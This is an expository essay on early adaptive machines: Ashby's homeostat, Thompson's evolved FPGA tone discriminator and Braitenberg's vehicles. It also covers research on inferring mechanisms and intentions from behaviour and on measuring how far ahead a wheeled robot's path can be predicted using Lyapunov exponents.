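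At this point the relay closes. Suppose that only unit 1's switch is in use, and that it changes the strength of the connection from unit 2 from 2 to a new value, a. The determinant is now 1 − 2a, so the system is stable if a is below one half. If the 25 positions of the switch held the values from −3 to 3 in steps of a quarter, 14 of them would make the system stable. The switch might stop at −2, which reverses the second connection and so compensates exactly for the first reversal. It might also stop at 0.25, which leaves the second connection in its original direction but makes it too weak to make the system unstable.

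### Ashby's demonstrations

Ashby carried out almost exactly this experiment. He let two units drive each other, controlled one connection by hand and left the other to the switch. When he reversed his connection, the magnets became unstable, and the first new position of the switch happened to restore stability. An upward push on unit 2 had moved unit 1 up before the reversal but moved it down once stability returned, so the switch had reversed its connection too. When Ashby reversed his connection again, the switch had to step three times before the system was stable.

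In another test, which Ashby thought of only after building the machine, he joined the magnets of two units with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made a stable arrangement of three units unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a wiring that was stable with the fibre in place. When Ashby gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again. The new wiring depended on the fibre, although no part of the machine detected it.

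In a third demonstration, the operator repeatedly moved the magnet of unit 1 through the same angle, and unit 2 received the effect through its switch. While the connection was strong, each movement drove unit 2 to its limit and the switch stepped. After the fourth change, the connection was so weak that unit 2 hardly moved, and the switch stayed there. An observer would have seen the response fade with repetition, much as an animal gets used to a harmless noise, but Ashby had not built in a mechanism for this.

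Before any of these tests, Ashby could predict that the search would stop with the magnets within their limits if the switches contained a suitable combination and reached it in time. He did not specify which combination that would be, how many steps the search would take, or whether a connection would end up reversed or merely weak. He estimated that the designer of an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables would have to adjust at least a thousand quantities to make it stable, whereas the designer of an ultrastable one would have to specify only about six.

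The homeostat's equations are approximately linear, so Ashby could have used the table of component values to test each of the 390,625 combinations for stability without switching on the machine. To find out which stable combination a particular run would reach, he would also have had to follow the magnets and switches through the search. Only this second problem resembles predicting the fate of the R pentomino, and even this calculation would be feasible because the machine is so small.

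According to the British Library (2016), the mathematician Norbert Wiener called ultrastability "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". Ashby's own account was more modest. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) reports that he thought the homeostat's novelty came entirely from the randomised upper level, not from any innate tendency of the machine to organise itself. That view may need qualifying, because the glass fibre helped determine which of the random values survived.

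### Why the search takes too long

If a homeostat adapts to one situation, then to another, and the first one returns, it has to search as though for the first time. It also has no partial success, since it either keeps each combination or discards it. Ashby admitted both faults but considered the search time a more serious problem.

Suppose each combination has one chance in ten of being stable in any given environment, and the machine finds a suitable one in an average of one second. If a single combination has to suit three independent environments, the chance falls to one in a thousand and the search takes about a minute and a half. For twenty environments, it takes 3.2 billion centuries. Adding parts causes the same problem. Ashby tested systems of equations with coefficients from a table of random numbers. He said the results proved little, but concluded that one should assume large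 random systems are unstable unless there is evidence to the contrary.

He then calculated how much difference it makes whether the parts must succeed at the same time. His example had a thousand variables, each with a one-in-two chance of becoming stable in any given second.

| How the variables become stable | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
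| One after another, each keeping its success | About 33 minutes |
| All at once but independently, each keeping its success | About 11 seconds |

The last two times differ from Ashby's, which were eight minutes and half a second. He seems to have multiplied by the probability where his own formula divides by it, and he did not include the wait for the slowest of the thousand variables. Neither correction affects his conclusion that keeping partial successes makes an otherwise impossible search easy.

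But a machine made of a thousand separate homeostats would not be much use either, because an animal's actions have to fit together. A learner driver has to change gear without swerving, but also to steer and brake together. Ashby therefore wanted a machine whose parts would be independent most of the time and interact when necessary. He called this a multistable system, in which each part adapts to the others as an animal adapts to its environment.

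Ashby tried to build a machine called DAMS, for "dispersive and multistable system". The index to his notebooks on ashby.info records a difficulty he met while working on its second version. When a machine corrects many connections one at a time, the more connections are already right, the more likely the next correction is to upset one of them. The machine therefore settles at a certain percentage adapted, and if it briefly does better, it drifts back.

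In a machine with a hundred connections, for example, each correction might repair one and have a 2 per cent chance of upsetting each of those that are already right. When twenty are right, a correction upsets 0.4 of them on average, so the machine improves, but by the time fifty are right it upsets one on average and the improvement stops. The 33-minute calculation assumed that successes are permanent, which is not true when parts affect each other.

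Another entry in the ashby.info index concerns how to invent a game for the second DAMS. Ashby's answer was to see what the machine was good at. He had set the homeostat's goal and left its wiring open, but with this machine he was apparently prepared to build it first and look for a suitable task afterwards.

### Whether a machine can outplay its designer

A machine that searches for its own wiring may end up with better wiring than its designer could have chosen. Ashby took up this possibility in *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, which the bibliography on ashby.info dates to 1952. Many people thought it self-evident that no machine can contain more design than its maker put into it, and some theologians had used the same principle to argue for the existence of God. Ada Lovelace expressed a similar doubt when she remarked that a computing machine can do only what we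 know how to order it to do. Alan Turing had answered her remark in 1950.

1. The design in a machine has to come from somewhere. Ashby does not dispute this.
2. The designer need not be the only source, because a machine can also take in information from its surroundings while it runs.
3. A random process can supply ways of playing that the designer would never have thought of. Most of them will be bad.
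4. The results of games distinguish the good from the bad. If the machine keeps what wins and changes what loses, its play will improve, although nobody has told it which moves are good.
5. Nothing in this process stops the improvement at the designer's own level. After enough games, the machine may therefore beat its designer.

The design in the finished player then comes from both the designer and the environment. Design must still have a source, but that principle no longer supports the conclusion people wanted to draw about the machine's ability.

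The designer still supplies the test of success, and therefore the machine's goal, but need not supply its skill, because recognising a solution is usually much easier than finding one. A beginner who knows the rule for checkmate can tell which of two grandmasters has won, and the rule takes only a few lines to write down.

The objection has more force when success is hard to define. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby warned that an ultrastable system with badly placed limits may pursue an inappropriate goal or fail to react to danger. Animals have the same weakness. They spit out strychnine because it is bitter, but they will swallow a tasteless poison.

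The fourth and fifth steps also leave out how long the search would take. A decisive game has only two possible outcomes, so even an ideal procedure would need at least twenty such games to pick the best of a million ways of playing. A blind search would need far more. Ashby's argument shows that the designer's ability does not limit the machine's, but it does not show that a search will surpass the designer within a human lifetime. That depends on whether the search can recognise and keep small improvements.

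### Thompson's evolved circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported a search that did keep small improvements and had far more possibilities than the homeostat's. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, he traced the idea of getting sophisticated behaviour from unusually few electronic parts back to Walter's tortoises. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with thousands of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by loading a new string of bits. He worked with 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and their settings took up 1,800 bits.

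The task was to tell two tones apart. Each was a square wave, a signal that jumps between two voltages, one at 1,000 cycles per second and the other at 10,000. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson did not provide one, and many people told him that the task could not be done. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, so one cycle of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long as a cell's response.

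Thompson started with fifty random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second bursts, each at one of two tones, and measured the output. The string's score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer produced the other 49 by combining and mutating earlier strings, favouring those with higher scores. Each test took about five seconds, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks while Thompson worked on something else.

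The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was more or less copying the input to the output. Around generation 650, the output for the lower tone had become mostly steady, and by generation 3,500 the circuit appeared to perform perfectly, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, then analysed the best circuit.

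The search had tested about 250,000 of some 10⁵⁴² possible strings. It could succeed because the score rewarded partial success, so a circuit that responded slightly differently to the two tones did better than one that responded identically. Thompson's earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed. He also had to adjust the scoring formula because circuits that just connected the input to the output were getting small undeserved scores, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson therefore contributed more to the result than the phrase "supplying a goal" suggests. But he did not specify which tone should give the high voltage, and the circuits switched from one convention to the other as they evolved.

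Thompson did not know how the circuit worked. To find out which cells mattered, he fixed their outputs at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, and in one case much worse. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

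A circuit diagram would not show such influences, just as Walter's did not show the light returning from the mirror, and they are much harder to work out in advance. Thompson pointed out that to design his circuit on paper, an engineer would have to consider equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Engineers normally avoid this by dividing a circuit into modules and restricting how these interact. Evolution did not need the restrictions, because it tested each circuit on the chip itself. (People who train language models also specify a measure of success and leave a search to find the mechanism.)

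The drawback of this method is that a circuit that uses every property of the chip may stop working when one of them changes. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. When he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. He could explain this afterwards. The circuit's only way of measuring time was the natural speed of its components, which varies with temperature.

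He also loaded the final generation into a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another circuit from that generation scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and a further hundred generations restored perfect performance. Thompson expected a different chip to cause similar trouble, because no two chips are exactly alike, but he did not try one in this experiment. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well.

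Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, did move an evolved circuit between chips, though they used a modern type of chip and a different circuit, which produced pulses at a chosen rate. They first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator into four chips of the same model and found that its frequency varied by almost 6 per cent from the slowest chip to the fastest. They then loaded the evolved circuit into three chips other than the one it had evolved on. Two gave no measurable output, and the third gave pulses at a completely different frequency. Even on its original chip, the circuit failed when they heated the chip to 62 °C and worked again once it had cooled.

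## Braitenberg's vehicles and the difficulty of inferring a mechanism from behaviour

Thompson knew the setting of every cell in his circuit, but he still could not say exactly how it told the tones apart. The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg thought that even a machine with two wires can be similarly hard to explain for someone who sees only its behaviour. His short book *Vehicles* (1984) describes fourteen types of imaginary machine, the first of which has one sensor and one motor. He explained how each one is built, then described its behaviour in words that people normally use only for animals and each other.

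*Valentino Braitenberg*, an article about his scientific work, credits him with the most comprehensive measurements of the mouse cortex. In 1965 he also tried to explain why so many nerve fibres cross from one side of the body to the other, suggesting that vertebrates may have inherited this from an ancestor that steered by smell. Crossing the wires in his vehicles makes a great difference to how they behave. His book about the vehicles contains only thought experiments, but the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in a review that all of them could be built, and that people had built very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

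### One sensor and one motor

Vehicle 1 has a sensor at the front and a motor at the back. The more the sensor detects, the faster the motor runs. Braitenberg's example was temperature, but light works the same way. Near a lamp, the vehicle moves four times as fast at one metre as at two, because the light is four times as bright. On a perfectly even floor it would travel in a straight line and only its speed would change. On a real floor, friction keeps pushing it slightly off course, so it wanders.

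The vehicle moves slowly in the dark, so it spends most of its time there. Someone who recorded its position once a minute would probably conclude that it prefers dark places, although it never turns away from a light. Braitenberg expected people to call it restless and alive.

### Two sensors and two wheels

The next vehicles have a sensor at each front corner and a motor-driven wheel at each rear corner. If the right wheel runs faster than the left, the vehicle turns left. A wire connects each sensor to one wheel, either on the same side or on the opposite side. The wire may be exciting, so that more light speeds up the wheel, or inhibiting, so that the wheel runs at full speed in the dark and more light slows it down. These two choices give four vehicles. Suppose each has a lamp ahead and to its left, so that its left sensor receives more light than its right.

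Vehicle 2a has straight, exciting wires. When the lamp is on its left, its left wheel runs faster, so it turns right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light gets weaker. Braitenberg called it a coward. If the lamp is exactly in front, both wheels run equally fast and the vehicle drives straight into it, though any small deviation to one side will grow.

In Vehicle 2b, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and stronger light makes that wheel turn faster. The vehicle therefore turns towards a lamp, speeds up as the light gets stronger, and hits the lamp at high speed. Braitenberg called the vehicle aggressive.

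Vehicle 3a, whose behaviour Braitenberg called love, has straight, inhibiting wires. The left wheel slows down more than the right one, which again turns the vehicle towards the lamp, but this time it slows down as it approaches. It stops facing the lamp, at the point where the light is strong enough to stop both wheels.

Vehicle 3b has crossed, inhibiting wires. Each sensor slows the wheel on the opposite side, so the vehicle turns away from the lamp. It moves slowly while it is near the lamp and speeds up as it leaves, perhaps towards another lamp. Braitenberg called it an explorer. *Understanding Behaviour from the Ground Up* (Motz, Goldstein and Smith, 2012) calls it promiscuous.

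### One turn in numbers

In this example, the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, and each unit of light adds one centimetre per second to a wheel's speed, or subtracts it if the wire is inhibiting. The inhibited wheels run at 10 centimetres per second in the dark. The vehicle's speed is the average of its two wheel speeds. Its turning rate, in radians per second, is their difference divided by the distance between the wheels.

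Suppose the left sensor of vehicle 2b reads 6 and the right one reads 4. The right wheel then runs at 6 centimetres per second and the left wheel at 4, so the vehicle moves forward at 5 and turns left at (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11.5 degrees. Half a second later it has turned nearly 6 degrees. The lamp is now closer and more nearly straight ahead, so the readings might be 6.5 and 5.5. With those readings, the speed rises to 6 centimetres per second and the turning rate halves.

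The vehicle's direction is under negative feedback, since turning towards the lamp reduces the difference that causes the turn. Its speed is under positive feedback, since moving closer increases the light, which makes the vehicle go faster until it hits the lamp.

With readings of 6 and 4, the four vehicles behave as follows:

| Vehicle | Left wheel | Right wheel | Speed (cm/s) | Direction of turn |
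|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 6 | 4 | 5 | Right |
| 2b | 4 | 6 | 5 | Left |
| 3a | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 | Left |
| 3b | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 | Right |

At this moment nobody could tell aggression (vehicle 2b) from love (vehicle 3a), because their wheel speeds are exactly the same. The speeds match because of the numbers chosen, but the two vehicles turn at the same rate whatever the readings are. In both, the right wheel's speed minus the left wheel's equals the left reading minus the right reading. An observer who recorded only the turns would therefore never discover the difference, although it shows in the vehicles' forward speeds. When the readings change to 6.5 and 5.5, vehicle 3a slows to 4 centimetres per second, while 2b speeds up to 6.

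### The law and its two claims

Braitenberg called the general lesson he drew from his vehicles the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page about a program that simulates the vehicles, gives the usual reading that it is much harder to guess a structure from its behaviour than to create one that behaves that way. Braitenberg added that people who analyse a mechanism from outside tend to overestimate its complexity.

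The first claim is about how hard the problem is, and the second is about the direction in which people go wrong. They are separate because someone might find it very hard to work out a mechanism and still be as likely to guess one that is too simple as one that is too complicated.

The first claim is plausible because an inventor needs only one mechanism that works, while an analyst has to exclude all the others that would work equally well. But the comparison is a little unfair, because Braitenberg could build a vehicle, see what it did and write about whatever was interesting, whereas the analyst has to explain a given behaviour. Invention would not be easy either if the inventor had to reproduce the flight of a particular housefly.

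### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, tested how easily an analyst could settle on the wrong mechanism. They used a Lego version of vehicle 2 with a network of living nerve cells from the cortex, grown in the laboratory, between the sensors and the wheels. Two ultrasonic sensors stimulated the network at different places. A computer recorded the order in which eight of the cells first fired, used it to determine which side the nearest obstacle was on, and steered the robot. The robot avoided every obstacle for 1,500 seconds.

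They then imagined a neurophysiologist with a different theory, that the network represents which side the obstacle is on by the total number of times its cells fire from moment to moment, regardless of which cells fire. They trained a statistical classifier on 80 per cent of the recordings and tested it on the rest, where it identified the correct sensor about 90 per cent of the time. This result would seem to support the theory, but the computer that steered the robot never used those totals.

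The classifier's results showed correctly that the totals contain information about which sensor was active. But a machine can contain information that doesn't affect what it does, a problem that also arose when researchers later applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. In principle, one could decide between the theories by changing the order of the first firings while keeping the totals the same, and seeing whether the robot steered differently. One of the article's reviewers, Ehud Ahissar, proposed designing an experiment to rule out the weaker theory. Marom and colleagues agreed that this might work for their robot, which has a single known mechanism, but they suspected that brains may have no single design principle.

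This is good evidence that a wrong explanation can fit very well, even with almost unlimited access to the data. It does not support the claim that people overestimate complexity, because the wrong theory left out which cells had fired and so was arguably simpler than the right one.

### Simon's ant

The economist Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave a reason for the second claim in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He described an ant walking home across a beach. It goes round some obstacles and climbs over others, so its path looks irregular and complicated. Simon argued that this complexity comes from the surface of the beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it meets it. Another small creature with its home in the same place might well take a very similar path. Simon also suggested that human behaviour looks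 complex largely because our surroundings are complex.

Braitenberg's vehicles illustrate the same point with a mechanism we know completely. In his lecture slides *Braitenberg vehicles*, the neuroscientist Gregor Schöner analyses a vehicle wired like 3a. Signals inside it run only from the sensors to the wheels. The feedback loop closes outside the vehicle, because its heading determines the difference between the two sensor readings, the difference determines the turning rate, and turning changes the heading.

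With one lamp there is one stable heading, towards the lamp. With two lamps far enough apart there are two, and between them lies an unstable heading from which the vehicle turns one way or the other. If the lamps are close together, the two stable headings merge into one. A vehicle that starts slightly to the left of the unstable heading will therefore go to the left-hand lamp, and an observer may well think that it has made a choice and look for the part that chooses. It has no such part. Schöner describes the vehicle's own physical state as the place that stores the decision. He could derive all of this from the wheel speeds and the distribution of light, so the choice is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. (Other surroundings are less kind to the analyst, and there is a proof that vehicle 2b can be chaotic.)

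A robot's body can also affect its behaviour. Motz and colleagues gave teams of psychology students identical robot controllers with identical programs and asked them to build the bodies. Some of the robots moved around an obstacle course without much help, while others kept getting stuck. The robots differed only in how they moved and where their sensors were, but they seemed to have different brains. In a later contest to collect table-tennis balls, faster robots generally did better on an empty floor, and slower, more manoeuvrable ones did better when there were boxes in the way.

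If Simon's ant walked straight home across a smooth floor, that would show that the beach had caused the bends in its earlier path, but not that the ant itself is simple, because it still has to find home. Desert ants keep track of how far they have walked, apparently by something like counting steps. When researchers fitted ants with stilts for the return journey, the ants walked past the nest. Someone who had seen only an ordinary walk home might easily have guessed too simple a mechanism.

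### What people say when they watch such machines

Psychologists knew long before Braitenberg how readily people attribute motives to moving objects. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of moving geometric shapes. According to the web page *heider and simmel*, all but one of the 34 people in the first group described the shapes as living beings, and 19 told a connected story. The shapes had no mechanism, but people had chosen every movement in the film, so the viewers were not wrong to detect some purpose behind it.

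Motz and colleagues gave a similar demonstration to a class of 25 students, using a real robot. Its program had three rules. By default, it drove forward for up to three seconds and then turned gently for up to eight. If one of its antennae touched something, it backed off and turned. If its light sensor detected a bright enough light, it drove forward at full speed and played a jingle. The students, who did not know the rules, called it frustrated, confused, happy and afraid of the dark. A typical remark was that it liked to hide behind boxes. But the robot also had two large false eyes, and Motz and colleagues did not compare it with a robot without them.

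The students may not have overestimated the mechanism. Nobody asked them how many rules they thought the robot had, and calling a machine "afraid" may just be a convenient way to describe it. *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?* (Levy and Mioduser, 2007) gives some support to this reading. Over five weekly sessions, six children in Israel, aged five and six, learned to program a Lego robot and explained what it was doing. The first task needed only one rule, to go forward on seeing a light, and three of the five children with usable recordings gave a purely technical explanation.

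In the second task, the robot drove forward on white paper and turned when its sensor reached a dark rug, so it kept circling the edge of the paper. This time none of the five children gave a purely technical explanation. One girl said that the robot did not want to see the rug. Levy and Mioduser suggest that children turn to psychological language when there are too many rules to keep track of, because one intention can summarise several rules. In each of the next two tasks, which were harder, two children gave purely technical explanations, perhaps because they had had more practice. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is very small.

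Psychological words used in this way can help us predict fairly well what kind of thing a machine will do. Anyone who thinks that the robot does not want to leave the paper will expect it to turn at the edge, and calling vehicle 2b aggressive is a good way of remembering that it will hit the lamp. But these predictions can fail when conditions change. Vehicle 3a stops further from a brighter lamp, because the light is strong enough to stop its wheels at a greater distance. If the lamp is four times as bright, it stops twice as far away. Someone who thinks that the vehicle loves lamps might expect it to come closer instead. Only someone who knows the wiring, or has tried several lamps, would predict what it does.

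Pantelis and Feldman (2010), in *Exploring the mental space of autonomous intentional agents*, compared people's impressions with the actual programs. Inspired by Braitenberg, they created twelve types of triangle that moved about a screen. Each triangle accelerated towards or away from its nearest neighbour, and six numbers set how strongly it did so, one for each of six distance ranges. Eight students each watched 220 scenes lasting 15 seconds and judged which triangles behaved alike. The researchers used these judgements to draw a map that placed similar-seeming triangles close together.

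Only one of the six numbers was clearly related to a triangle's position on the map. It governed the response to a neighbour roughly 5 to 8 centimetres away, and had an absolute correlation of 0.80 with one of the map's two dimensions. That distance ranked fourth of the six in how often viewers saw it, so frequency alone does not explain the result. In a second experiment, seven other students controlled one of the objects with a mouse, which should have let them test how the triangles reacted. Again only this number stood out, with a correlation of 0.62. Pantelis and Feldman had also changed the question, so it is unclear whether the mouse helped. The viewers' judgements gave little information about the other five numbers in either experiment.

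People do better when they choose a goal from a short list. IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, a report from an American graduate training programme, describes simulated creatures that were always in one of four states, such as fleeing or looking for food. Viewers named the correct state 52 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. They were not asked to identify the mechanism behind it, and could not have done so from this evidence.

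### When inference succeeds

A vehicle's mechanism is much easier to infer from its behaviour when the observer has a short list of possibilities. Suppose she can control a lamp and knows that the vehicle is one of Braitenberg's four. She puts the lamp to one side and sees whether the vehicle turns towards it or away, then makes the lamp brighter and sees whether the vehicle speeds up or slows down. These two tests identify the wiring. Without the list, the same results would fit countless mechanisms. Marom and colleagues cite a stronger result from the mathematical theory of learning: if the class of possible rules is too large, even an infinite number of observations may not be enough to find the right one.

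An observer also cannot tell some mechanisms apart by moving the lamp. A vehicle with straight, exciting wires could have sensors that squint, so that the left sensor looks to the right and the right sensor looks to the left. Its left wheel would respond to light on the right, as in vehicle 2b, and no arrangement of lamps would reveal the difference. Covering the left sensor would reveal it, because this stops the right wheel of vehicle 2b, which then turns right, but stops the left wheel of the squinting vehicle, which then turns left. Walter had made a similar point about his two-element machines, some of which an observer could identify only by interfering with them.

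The children in Israel did some of this for themselves. One boy, Ron, shone a torch on different parts of the robot until he found the spot that reacted, and then described how the sensor worked. The interviewer's questions, such as what the robot did on the rug or whether it always turned, also helped. With these prompts, 19 of the 22 explanations were purely technical, compared with 7 of 22 without them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because the prompted answers always came after the unprompted ones.

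Interfering with a machine reveals less when its parts affect each other in ways nobody has thought of. Thompson's tests on his circuit showed which cells it needed, but not how the unconnected ones affected the output.

### Machines that nobody designed

The law compares an analyst with an inventor who knows what he has built. Braitenberg described machines that have no such inventor. His vehicle 6 comes from a crude form of evolution, in which someone hastily copies vehicles that have stayed on a table and lets the others fall off. The copies contain mistakes, a few of which are improvements. Slashdot's review of the book, *vehicles experiments in synthetic psychology*, quotes his description of chance as "a source of intelligence that is much more powerful than any engineering mind".

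The first claim still partly holds for such machines, because producing them can be easier than explaining them, as it was with Thompson's circuit. But the person who runs the search no longer has the inventor's advantage. Although Thompson knew what his circuit was for and could do as he liked with it, he had to analyse it much as a stranger would.

The goal of an evolved machine may be easier to recognise than its mechanism. IGERT also reports an experiment in which people could accurately infer the goals of simulated creatures by watching them. The creatures' actions had evolved according to their past success.

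The second claim holds only partly for evolved machines. An engineer who saw only the output of Thompson's circuit would probably have guessed that it contained a clock and many more cells than it did, overestimating the number of parts. But the engineer would hardly have guessed how much the circuit depended on the physical properties of the chip, and so would have underestimated its complexity in that respect.

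## Measuring how far ahead a simple robot can be predicted

An observer who cannot work out a robot's mechanism can still measure how long forecasts of its path stay accurate. In *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, Nehmzow and Walker (2003) did this for a wheeled robot by estimating its Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a small error in the starting state grows.

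### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even though the system is deterministic. Nobody can measure a robot's position exactly, so if the robot is chaotic, even a perfect simulation that starts a centimetre off will soon describe a different run. This obstacle is different from the one in the Game of Life, where a simulation of the R pentomino gives the right answer, however long it takes, because the starting pattern can be written down exactly.

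Call the starting error d₀ and the Lyapunov exponent L. After a time t, the error is roughly

d = d₀ × e^(Lt)

If L is 0.3 per second, for example, the error doubles every 2.3 seconds. A system has one exponent for each independent quantity in its state, but the largest soon dominates, so "the exponent" usually means the largest one.

The exponent is an average, so the error may shrink for a while. Suppose two runs are 1 millimetre apart, then 2, 1.5 and 6 millimetres apart one, two and three seconds later. The error changes by factors of 2, 0.75 and 4. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.69, −0.29 and 1.39, which average 0.60 per second. The exact definition takes this average over an infinitely long run and for an infinitely small error.

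To find the prediction horizon, one sets d equal to the largest error one can tolerate and solves for the time:

horizon = ln(tolerance / d₀) / L

In their review *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out that the horizon depends mainly on L. The starting error and the tolerance affect it much less because they enter only through a logarithm.

### A robot under a camera

Nehmzow and Walker used one Pioneer II robot in a square pen with smooth, light-coloured walls. An overhead camera logged its position every 250 milliseconds. The robot followed the wall in one task and acted as a "robotic billiard ball" in the other, crossing the pen and turning away from whatever it met. They ran the second task in three versions of the pen.

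| Task | Pen | Recording | Positions logged | Exponent (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall following | Empty | 54 minutes | 13,041 | About 0.1 |
| Bouncing | Empty | 109 minutes | 26,196 | About 0.3 |
| Bouncing | Obstruction in the centre | 125 minutes | 29,996 | About 0.3 |
| Bouncing | Obstruction off centre | 136 minutes | 32,794 | About 0.3 |

They could use a long recording instead of starting the robot twice from the same place, because a robot often returns almost to an earlier position, heading in almost the same direction. Using a method devised by the physicist Alan Wolf and his colleagues, the analyst treats such a pair of moments as two nearly identical starts, measures how fast the paths that follow separate, and averages over many pairs. The camera recorded no headings, but one can reconstruct the missing part of the state from several successive positions, as *Dynamics,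 Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes.

Nehmzow and Walker had expected wall following to be more predictable. The program keeps correcting the robot's distance from the wall, so errors in that direction die away. An error along the wall persists but should not grow. They thought the exponent would be very close to zero under ideal conditions, such as a simulation.

They concluded that the robot's program affects its behaviour far more than its surroundings do. This would help designers, who can choose the program but often not the surroundings. They also wrote that the results "require further consolidation", and they proposed, but had not yet run, a test in a pen of a different shape, where they expected 0.1 and 0.3 again.

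### The horizon in seconds

Suppose we know the robot's starting position to within 1 centimetre and can tolerate an error of 1 metre. The ratio of these distances is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. The prediction horizon is then 4.6/0.1 = 46 seconds for wall following and 4.6/0.3, or about 15 seconds, for bouncing. Measuring the starting position more precisely extends both horizons only slowly.

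| Starting error | Wall following | Bouncing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 23 s | 8 s |
| 1 cm | 46 s | 15 s |
| 1 mm | 69 s | 23 s |
| 0.01 mm | 115 s | 38 s |

Measuring the bouncing robot's starting position a thousand times more precisely, to a hundredth of a millimetre, extends the forecast by only 23 seconds. Forecasting one minute ahead would require measuring that position to within about 15 millionths of a millimetre, and forecasting two minutes ahead would require an error smaller than a proton.

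These figures are rough because Nehmzow and Walker gave the exponents to one digit. An exponent of "about 0.1" could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, which puts the horizon for wall following between 31 and 92 seconds.

The formula also holds only while the error is small, and a metre is not small in a laboratory pen. The walls limit how far apart two runs can get, so the error's growth must eventually slow. *Predictability in the large* proposes instead measuring directly how long an error takes to grow from a given size to the tolerance. For the Pioneer, one could search the recording for pairs of moments when its state was nearly the same, with positions within a centimetre, and time how long the paths from those moments take to get a metre apart.

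Noise also limits how far ahead a robot can be predicted. A real robot's wheels slip and its sensors give slightly different readings in the same place, so new errors keep appearing after the start. If slipping adds a millimetre of error in the first second or so, knowing the starting position to a hundredth of a millimetre helps little. The forecast for the bouncing robot would then fail after about 24 seconds instead of 38.

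### Whether the recordings show chaos

Noise also makes the exponents harder to interpret. Two stretches of path that start close together will separate if the robot is chaotic, but also if its wheels slip at random. Schreiber, in *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods*, warns against using Wolf's method unless one already knows the system is deterministic, because the method does not check whether the separation is exponential.

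One can check this by plotting the logarithm of the average separation against time. The slope counts as an exponent only if part of the plot is reasonably straight. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* shows such a straight section for a chaotic laser. Schreiber made the same kind of plot from 2,000 intervals between a healthy person's heartbeats. Stretches that began alike separated quickly, but the plot was curved and soon levelled off, so any slope would have depended on where he measured it.

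Nehmzow and Walker show that one of their estimates settled at about 0.27 per second after 100 iterations. This suggests the calculation was sound, but an average can settle even if the growth was not exponential. They also remark that the exponent for wall following should be nearly zero under ideal conditions, yet it came out at 0.1. If they are right, disturbances in the real pen probably account for most of that 0.1 and may account for some of the 0.3 as well.

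The comparison between the two tasks is more reliable. Schreiber thinks such numbers are often dubious as absolute values but may still be useful for comparing recordings made in the same way. Nehmzow and Walker used the same robot, camera and pen for both tasks, and the threefold difference between the tasks is large.

### Pens with curved walls

The claim that the surroundings hardly matter is less secure, because the shape of an obstacle affects how quickly nearby paths separate. If two ideal balls travelling side by side in slightly different directions hit a flat wall, they leave it with the same small difference in direction, so the distance between them grows steadily rather than exponentially. If they hit a round post instead, they strike it at points where its surface faces different ways, and the difference in direction increases with every such bounce.

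Adding a round post to an empty rectangular pen therefore makes an ideal ball's motion chaotic. Nehmzow and Walker's obstructions were cylinders, so if the Pioneer had bounced like an ideal ball, its exponent would have been zero in the empty pen and positive in the other two. It was 0.3 in all three, so most of the robot's sensitivity probably came from something other than the shape of the pen. It could have come from the way the program turned the robot at the walls, as Nehmzow and Walker concluded, or from noise.

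For a robot that does bounce like a ball, the shape of the pen matters a great deal. Vasconcelos, Miranda-Filho and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction between a robot and Bunimovich stadium billiards*, programmed a small robot to leave each wall at the angle at which it had arrived. They built six pens with the same floor area of 2.57 square metres. One was a circle, and the others were stadiums, with two straight sides joined by semicircles. For each pen they made five recordings of 15 minutes. The exponent was 0.03, give or take 0.03, in the circle and between 0.36 and 0.47 in the stadiums. (They do not state the unit of time, so these values cannot be set beside the Pioneer's.)

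The measurements agree very well with theory, but the method guaranteed some of that agreement. Vasconcelos and colleagues took the times and angles of the collisions from the film and put them into the equations for an ideal ball, which already include the curvature of the wall. They also compared pairs of runs that began almost identically, a simpler test that avoids this problem. In the circle the two runs stayed close together, while in a stadium they were completely different after four collisions.

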